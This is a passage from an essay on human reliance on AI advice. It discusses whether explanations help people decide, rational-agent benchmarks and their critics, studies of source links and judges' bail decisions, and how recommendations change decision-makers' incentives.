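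The diagnosis example shows that complementary performance is possible without certainty. A doctor who sees only the second test, but is given the AI's prediction and the name of the main test, can be right more often than she or the AI would be alone. She still has not verified the prediction the way one can check a path through a maze, because the AI is wrong about one patient in five when the explanation names the first test.

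Fok and Weld could answer that verification comes in degrees. They accept that an explanation can help by making checking easier, just as a path that stops nine tenths of the way to the exit would. But their claim is then the much weaker one that explanations help when they make it easier to judge whether the AI is right. They acknowledge that their theory may seem obvious, but note that most work on explanations has pursued other goals.

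Guo and colleagues reject the stronger claim, arguing that verifiability guarantees usefulness only if the explanation directly reveals the state, and that this condition leaves out how explanations, predictions and features relate to one another. An explanation that doesn't verify any individual answer, such as a statement of the AI's overall accuracy, can still prompt people to make better use of what they see or already know.

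The maze path fits their account better than it first appears. The path helps by directing the reader's attention to the few walls that matter. A path on blank paper would not show whether the AI had made a mistake, because the reader also needs to see the walls. The two sides therefore agree about the mazes and disagree mainly about tasks in which even the most careful reader would remain unsure.

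They also agree that an explanation can be useful without being *faithful*, that is, without reflecting how the AI actually reached its answer. A path that the AI made up afterwards still proves that the exit is reachable. But faithfulness may be essential when people cannot check the answer itself. Naming the main test helps the doctor only because the AI relied on that test, and a test named at random would not help her decide when to overrule the AI. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes a user study of AI-supported fact-checking, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate requirements. Sun warns that a readable but unfaithful explanation may give people unjustified confidence and hide the model's weaknesses.

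### Sources that few people open

When a language model links to its sources, readers can check its answers, but they have to decide whether to open the links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Participants did not know this and received no feedback. Some answers came with a written explanation, some with three links to real and mostly accurate sources, some with both and some with neither.

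| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers (per cent) | Agreed with wrong answers (per cent) | Overall accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

People who saw only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Explanations increased agreement with both, while sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it for wrong ones.

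Which display is best depends on how accurate the model is. Sources alone led to the highest accuracy here, but adding an explanation made people more likely to accept correct answers. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about 57 per cent of the time, they would be more accurate with sources and an explanation than with sources alone. They would still accept 76.9 per cent of the wrong answers, so the higher accuracy would not mean they had become better at spotting errors.

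All 308 participants saw links to sources on four questions, but 189 did not open any. Opening a link was associated with spending 2.11 minutes on a question instead of 1.08. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who did not. Part of this gap may exist because more careful people chose to open the links.

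Everyone earned the same $3.75, so participants who cared only about money had no reason to spend the extra minute. Not opening the links may have been their best response, and it does not show that they would ignore sources when the answer mattered to them. But saving effort cannot fully explain participants' mistakes, because even those who had opened a source accepted the wrong answer 63 per cent of the time.

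Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so people could have spotted the problem without opening anything. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, and with 83.3 per cent when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not vary the contradictions experimentally, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, people usually accepted the answer despite the contradiction in front of them. This counts as rational only under a benchmark that assumes even a simple comparison was not worth the effort.

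### Can effort excuse everything?

Researchers can always assume that people use their attention optimally if they infer how burdensome a task is from whether people do it. They can explain a doctor who never opens a file by assuming that she finds reading it burdensome, one who always opens it by assuming that she finds it easy, and one who opens it only on some days by assuming that she is more tired on the others. All three then count as behaving optimally, so the standard cannot identify mistakes.

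Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran the maze experiments, suggest that explanations failed in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues because the reviews were too easy to judge and the explanations for the law-school questions were too complicated. Both suggestions are plausible, but nobody had measured how much effort it took to judge the reviews or understand the explanations, and the same theory could also have explained a success. The maze researchers had also predicted that highlights would reduce over-reliance in the medium-sized mazes. When this did not happen, they suggested that those mazes had not been hard enough.

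Varying the costs or rewards makes the theory easier to test. Suppose opening a file costs a doctor 0.10, so she follows the AI without opening it. If a correct diagnosis becomes worth ten times as much, reading is worthwhile up to a cost of 0.67, and she should start opening files after "condition" predictions. If she doesn't, a cost of 0.10 cannot explain why she wasn't reading before. The maze studies tested such predictions by varying the size of the maze, the format of the path and the bonus, and most were correct.

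Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues did something similar for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one considers. In their experiment, as Wesslen and colleagues describe it, people estimated when a bus would arrive under four combinations of penalties for time and for error. The theory predicts the most anchoring when the penalty for time is high and there is none for error, because further adjustment then adds to the penalty without any benefit. The results supported the theory, and incentives reduced the bias.

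People can respond to incentives in the right direction without responding optimally. Someone who gives accuracy a tenth of its proper weight will check more often when the bonus rises, but still not often enough. To detect this, researchers must measure the burden of effort separately and compare it with the reward in the same units.

Vasconcelos and colleagues took a step towards this in their last study, with 76 people. Participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and fewer credits for a maze that also had an explanation. The researchers adjusted the smaller reward after each choice to find out how many credits people would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for highlights on medium mazes than on easy ones. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (roughly 2 cents) for highlights than for written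 directions.

The exact amounts are uncertain because the published formula sometimes raises the reward after a participant has accepted a lower one. People were willing to pay more for highlights on medium mazes than on easy ones, even though highlights had not reduced over-reliance on either. They may have valued the highlighted path because it made the task quicker, without using it to catch more of the AI's mistakes. The study also used new participants, so it could not show whether the people who found checking most burdensome were the ones who over-relied on the AI.

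No cost of information could justify some errors, so researchers can identify them without measuring that cost. The person who reads the second test backwards has already read it, and she could do much better by reversing every diagnosis, without reading anything more. Researchers could defend her choices only by adding a further cost, for working out what a positive result means, and they would then have to measure that cost too. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean developed general tests for such errors, which compare people's choices across different rewards and can show that no cost of information would explain them.

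## Objections to the rational standard and the replies

A doctor who weighs effort against accuracy is still maximising an expected payoff, but one that subtracts the effort. Some critics reject expected-payoff maximisation as a standard altogether. Others accept it in principle but doubt that researchers can know the payoffs and probabilities it requires.

### People do not reason like Bayesians

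Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, summarise the evidence against modelling people as maximisers of expected utility. People's choices change with the wording of the options, their estimates stay too close to the first number they see, and they misjudge high and low probabilities. Many problems are also too complex for anyone to solve optimally. Measuring doctors against a perfect Bayesian might then seem to hold them to a standard no person could meet.

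Hullman and colleagues reply that this misreads the benchmark's purpose. They use the rational agent to define the best possible use of the information, so that researchers have a fixed point to measure from. They do not predict that people will behave rationally, or even nearly so. In the diagnosis example, the benchmark of 0.775 depends only on the patients, the tests and the payoffs, not on how doctors actually decide.

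The objection is stronger when researchers use a rational model to explain why people fall short of the benchmark. Guo and colleagues describe a misoptimising agent that makes random errors but still chooses the better action more often than the worse one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to such "noisily rational" models because people's errors are systematic. For example, the person who reads the second test backwards is right only 37.5 per cent of the time, whereas a misoptimising agent with correct beliefs would be right at least half the time, however noisy its choices. Someone who used that model to predict how much an explanation would help this person could be badly wrong, even with the correct benchmark.

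The four sources of loss also need careful interpretation. A doctor may follow a rule such as "believe the AI unless it surprises me" without forming a prior or updating it. Researchers can still calculate the loss from this rule, but calling it "prior loss" would not show that she has a mistaken belief about how common the condition is.

### Doubts about expected utility

The economist Maurice Allais challenged expected utility theory in 1953 with two choices. The first is between one million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice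 implies that 0.11 × u(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. People who defend this pattern of choices say that certainty has a value of its own and that Savage's axioms are too strict.

Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that many people also prefer known odds to unknown ones, in ways that no single set of probabilities can explain. Suppose the doctor who reads only the second test, and is right 62.5 per cent of the time, hears that an AI is right somewhere between 55 and 90 per cent of the time. She must either always follow it or never follow it. If she treats every figure in the range as equally likely, the average is 72.5 per cent and she should follow it. If she guards against the worst case of 55 per cent, she should not. If the true figure is 72.5 per cent, her caution will lose ten correct diagnoses per hundred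 patients. Whether that caution is irrational depends on the theory of rationality.

Most uses of the benchmark can avoid these disputes. A hospital that counts correct diagnoses over thousands of patients can maximise the expected number without taking a position on Allais's gambles, because luck largely averages out. Experimenters can also remove Ellsberg's kind of uncertainty by telling participants how accurate the AI is, which the sufficient-information condition often requires anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory, but they do not object to preferences that are coherent within a limited task, which is all the benchmark requires.

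An average can still leave out things that matter. The expected number of errors does not reflect the risk to a hospital if all of an AI's errors occur on the same day. A hundred missed diagnoses also count the same whether they are scattered across a city or concentrated in one neighbourhood.

Savage limited his theory to what he called "small worlds", in which a person can list the possible states and consequences in advance. Experiments are small worlds by design, unlike hospital wards. One reader of Jessica Hullman's blog, who had studied patients whose condition suddenly worsens, wrote that the possible actions range from hanging a bag of fluids to calling the resuscitation team. The reader added that it is hard to tell whether a model's prediction was right, because successful treatment prevents the predicted decline. Researchers can calculate a benchmark for a ward only after simplifying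 the problem, and the result will depend on how they simplify it.

### Simple rules that beat optimisation

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends a different standard, *ecological rationality*, which judges a rule by how well it suits the environment where people use it. He argues that people often have to estimate probabilities from a few cases, where a method that tries to use all the information may mistake chance features of the sample for real patterns. A simple rule that ignores most of the information avoids this error.

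In the diagnosis example, suppose a doctor has records of 12 past patients, three for each combination of test results. For each combination, she adopts the diagnosis that was right for most of the three patients. A Bayesian would do the same if she started with an independent uniform prior on the probability of the condition for each combination. A colleague ignores the records and always follows the first test. The table shows both doctors' average accuracy on new patients, in the original example and in one where the two tests swap roles.

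| Strategy | First test more informative | Second test more informative |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from 12 past patients | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Follow the first test | 0.775 | 0.625 |
| Know the true probabilities | 0.775 | 0.775 |

The simple rule beats the Bayesian learner in the original example but loses to her after swapping the tests' roles. It succeeds only where it fits the environment, so a person must already know something about the tests to choose it wisely.

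The rule never beats the agent who knows the true probabilities, so the benchmark remains an upper limit. Gigerenzer's argument is a stronger objection when participants have seen only a sample of past cases. The rational agent they are compared with has to learn from the same sample, and what it learns depends on its starting beliefs. Different starting beliefs give different benchmarks, and a participant with a well-chosen rule may beat the one the researchers calculated.

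Simple rules are useful comparisons. Reliance studies already use one as their baseline, which is to always follow the AI or always follow the human. If doctors given an elaborate explanation do worse than they would by following the first test, the hospital should probably teach them that rule before looking for a better explanation.

### Whose payoffs?

Two doctors with identical beliefs may choose differently because one worries more about missed cases and the other about unnecessary treatment. An accuracy benchmark would count at least one of them as mistaken. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has raised a further worry, "value collapse". As Hullman and colleagues describe it, giving people a clear set of values to aim for can reduce the variety in their behaviour in harmful ways. For instance, doctors graded only on accuracy may spend less time making sure patients understand the diagnosis.

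Hullman and colleagues answer that vague payoffs would not preserve people's values, since participants would have to guess what the researchers want. Researchers who want to know what people value should study that directly, without grading their decisions. They can then give the payoffs they find to new participants in a second experiment. Hullman and colleagues cite the bus-arrival study by Fernandes and colleagues as an example.

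This reply works well for experiments, which last about an hour, but it does not help much when a hospital uses the experiment's scoring rule as a performance target for years.

Guo and colleagues offer a more technical reply. They use V-shaped scoring rules to compare two signals at every threshold, so evaluators don't have to agree on how bad each error is. This covers any disagreement about payoffs that depend only on the action and on whether the patient has the condition, but not payoffs that also depend on who the patient is.

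Suppose half of all patients are young and half are old, and half of each group have the condition. Tool A is always right about old patients but no better than a coin toss for young ones. Tool B is right 60 per cent of the time for everyone. For a doctor who knows each patient's age, A is at least as good as B at every threshold, and if every patient counts equally, A's accuracy is 75 per cent and B's is 60 per cent. But if each diagnosis of a young patient matters w times as much as one of an old patient, A's expected score for one old and one young patient is 1 + 0.5w and B's is 0.6 + 0.6w, so B is better when w is greater than 4.

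Evaluators can avoid the mistake by comparing the tools separately for each age group. They would then find that A is better for old patients and B for young ones, so neither is better for both. The same applies to any other characteristic that might affect the payoffs, and the more of these there are, the less often one tool will be better for every group.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further, because they think some values may be incommensurable, meaning that people have no common scale for weighing them. They suggest representing such values by intervals or several separate scores. A hospital could similarly calculate the value of an explanation over a range of thresholds, and accept that it sometimes won't be able to say which explanation is best.

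### The laboratory and the ward

Even if an experiment specifies its payoffs perfectly, they may not match people's motives in the real world. People vote partly to feel like good citizens, and they study flight details closely when they have an important meeting to reach. A bonus of a few cents reproduces neither motive. Hullman and colleagues concede the point, calling any inference from an experiment to the world "a leap of faith", but they argue that researchers should at least understand the artificial world they have created.

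Experiments also differ from practice in what people know and how they work, as well as in payoffs. Hullman notes that hospitals may decide whether to adopt a model by having doctors and the model label the same scans, although doctors at work can gather more information before they decide. The reader who commented on her blog also described a surgeon who learned how much danger a patient was in by entering the patient's details into a risk model's form, and who gained more from doing this than from the model's prediction. An experiment that gave every participant the completed form would miss that benefit, and so would a benchmark calculated from the experiment.

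People's responses may also depend on how often they see recommendations. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who always responds to an algorithm once the share of cases with a recommendation passes a threshold. If the threshold is 60 per cent, a trial that shows recommendations in half the cases will underestimate their effect in a court that shows them in every case. The paper also considers the opposite, that people respond less once they have as many alerts as they can handle. Neither model shows which response is more common, but either response could make even a careful trial misleading.

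These problems affect every experiment on AI advice, including those that don't use a rational-agent benchmark. Researchers can at least recalculate the benchmark with the hospital's own payoffs and case records, which they cannot do for how people would have behaved there.

### What researchers cannot observe

Mistakes can be hard to identify in records of real decisions. A judge may detain a defendant whose predicted risk is low because she saw something in the courtroom, because she cares about different consequences, or because she misjudged the risk. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) examines when researchers can distinguish misjudged risk from private information and different preferences.

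Researchers can observe whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases that defendant. Rambachan proves in a 2022 draft that if the missing outcomes could take any value, or if every characteristic of a defendant could affect the judge's priorities, then any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate beliefs. Researchers therefore have to rule out some of these possibilities before they can detect mistakes.

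Suppose a defendant's record matters to a judge only as evidence of the risk that the defendant will miss court. If her beliefs are accurate, she releases defendants whose risk, given everything she knows, is below some threshold and detains those whose risk is above it. If the defendants she releases despite long records miss court 50 per cent of the time, her threshold must be at least 50 per cent. If those she detains despite short records would have missed court at most 30 per cent of the time, her threshold must be at most 30 per cent. No threshold meets both conditions, so if both are true, she has made mistakes, whatever she learned in the courtroom.

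Nobody can observe how often detained defendants would have missed court if released, but New York City assigns judges to cases almost at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, so the behaviour of those whom lenient judges release puts limits on how often those whom strict judges detain would have missed court. Applying the test to decisions from 2008 to 2013, Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes. These judges' beliefs about risk varied too little between defendants at predictably low risk and those at predictably high risk.

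An algorithm should not necessarily replace judges who make mistakes. Rambachan scored outcomes by a weighted average of missed court appearances and detentions, assuming the worst about what could not be learned from the data. When the algorithm made only the decisions at the extremes of risk, where the mistakes occurred, the results were at least as good as the judges' and up to 20 per cent better. When it made every decision, the results could be up to 25 per cent worse, depending on the weights.

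The test still depends on deciding what judges may properly care about. In other work on risk assessments, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were less willing to accept harsh recommendations for young defendants, and suggested that they were following a long-standing norm of leniency towards the young. A researcher who assumed that age matters only as evidence of risk could count that leniency as a mistake. Guo and colleagues' method of adding people's decisions to the benchmark has a similar limit. Researchers can use it to detect that people know something missing from the data, but not to learn what those people were trying to achieve.

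### When overruling the AI costs extra

A recommendation can also change the payoffs of the person who receives it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) studies people for whom an error is worse if they made it against the algorithm's advice. A doctor who overrules a warning and turns out to be wrong may face a malpractice suit. A judge who releases a defendant against advice risks a scandal if the defendant commits a crime. A judge who needlessly jails someone may escape criticism, because nobody sees what the person would have done if released.

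In their model, a false alarm costs c₁, a missed case costs c₂, and missing a case after the AI has warned of it costs an additional Δ. After a warning, the doctor therefore diagnoses the condition whenever its probability is above

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

In the diagnosis example, both errors carry a loss of 1, so the threshold is one half if Δ is zero. The AI predicts "condition" for patients who test positive only on the second test, although their probability of having it is only 0.4. A doctor who sees both tests would normally overrule the AI. But if Δ is greater than 0.5, her threshold falls below 0.4 and she follows it. This lowers her accuracy from 0.775 to 0.725, although she knows the probabilities, reads both tests and chooses the best action for herself.

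McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion could have the same effect without any lawsuit. If the doctor treats the AI's recommendation as her reference point and weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains, she behaves as though Δ were (λ − 1) × c₂. She would then follow the AI for these patients if λ exceeded 1.5.

This doctor over-relies on the AI when scored by the hospital's payoffs, but she makes no mistake by her own. The hospital is entitled to use its own payoffs because it wants correct diagnoses, but it should not conclude that she needs training in probability. She would learn nothing new about the patient from an explanation. It might still help if it gave her a documented reason for overruling the AI, since that could reduce the penalty she fears.

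The AI could also give no recommendation for patients with only the second test positive. The doctor would then have nothing to overrule, and her accuracy would return to 0.775. McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that withholding uncertain risk scores can improve the decisions of people who dislike going against them. They also find that adding an explicit recommendation to a risk score only distorts such people's decisions, because the score already contains the information.

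The model is theoretical, and the evidence for it is indirect. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright, who isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that the recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. Measuring Δ for doctors would probably require comparing hospitals that treat overruled advice differently.

### Purposes other than accuracy

Explanations can serve people other than the decision-maker and purposes other than making the correct decision. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, distinguishes the proximate aim of explaining something about a model from the ultimate aims that the explanation serves. In Buchholz's means-end account, which Guo and colleagues cite as a call to connect explanations with practice, the choice of method depends on what someone wants to explain, to whom and why. Buchholz's ends are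 states of mind, such as holding true beliefs, whereas Guo and colleagues judge explanations by decisions. The two approaches are close when the end is true belief, because a strictly proper scoring rule rewards accurate beliefs directly.

Understanding is harder to score. Páez puts it at the centre of explainable AI, and Guo and colleagues cite his view that properties such as faithfulness are neither necessary nor sufficient for improving understanding. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes defining understanding through human abilities. Researchers could then test whether a person can predict what a model will do or notice when it has gone wrong. Each test has a right answer, so each can be a decision problem. Anyone who thinks understanding is more than a set of abilities will find such a score incomplete.

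Other purposes can become decision problems too. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a developer uses explanations to repair a model, and the payoff is the repaired model's accuracy on new data. The approach also works well for *contestation*, in which a person challenges a decision about them. Suppose a lender refuses a loan, and one refusal in ten rests on an error in the applicant's record. A successful appeal is worth 1 to the applicant and a failed one loses 0.2. Appealing without further information has an expected payoff of 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08, so the applicant does better to accept the refusal. If an explanation lists the records behind the decision, the applicant can spot any error and appeal only if there is one, for an expected payoff of 0.1. Even a perfectly rational applicant gains from this explanation, because it shows model inputs the applicant had not seen.

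The rational standard can also include learning, provided that researchers count later cases. A doctor who uses only the second test is right 62.5 per cent of the time. If the AI's explanations eventually teach her that the first test is more reliable, she will be right 77.5 per cent of the time, even without the AI. Experimenters could measure this by testing doctors without the AI some weeks later. Scoring only the decisions made with the AI would miss most of this benefit.

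Accountability fits the rational standard only in part. The standard can cover an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model used race, because the question has a true answer and the auditor must decide whether to impose a penalty. But holding lenders to account also means asking them to justify what they did. Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, opposes the view that explanation methods reveal a model's reasons for its classifications. If he is right, a lender who hands over a list of feature weights has supplied evidence about the model but not a justification, and changing the payoff function would not make it one.

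Another objection is that a court may owe a person it detains an explanation out of respect, even if the explanation cannot change the outcome or help the person decide anything. Researchers could add a fixed payoff for giving an explanation, but a false or unintelligible one would then earn the same payoff as a good one. They could reward only explanations that are true and clear, but they would then have decided what respect requires before doing the calculation. It seems better to treat such a duty as a constraint, so that an institution first rules out explanations that fail to meet it and then chooses among the rest by how much they improve decisions.

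### Must a rival standard be equally rigorous?

Hullman and colleagues accept that researchers may reject Bayesian decision theory, but ask them to justify whatever they use instead "with equivalent rigor", for example by deriving it from interpretable assumptions and mathematical laws. They say alternatives rarely achieve this as well as statistical decision theory does.

Part of this demand is fair. Anyone who says that people decided badly should define what deciding well would have been, and do so before seeing the results. Grading people in an experiment on information or payoffs they never received would fail this test under any theory of rationality.

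Expecting every rival to have the same kind of foundation is less fair. Savage's theorem does not show that everyone ought to satisfy his axioms, and Allais's critics and defenders disagree about whether everyone should. Some rivals do have their own axioms. In 1989, for example, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived a rule from axioms for people who consider a range of probabilities and guard against the worst of them, as the cautious doctor does. Gigerenzer's simple rules are supported instead by how well they predict new cases. That may be the more relevant test for a doctor with 12 past patients to learn from.

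The numbers that go into a benchmark should also be justified. The theorems do not determine how bad a missed diagnosis is or which past patients resemble future ones. In their chest X-ray example, Guo and colleagues set the payoff of forgoing a biopsy at 0.5 "for demonstration purposes", which is reasonable in a demonstration. A hospital that used the same calculation to choose which AI explanations to show its doctors would have to defend that number on grounds other than the axioms.
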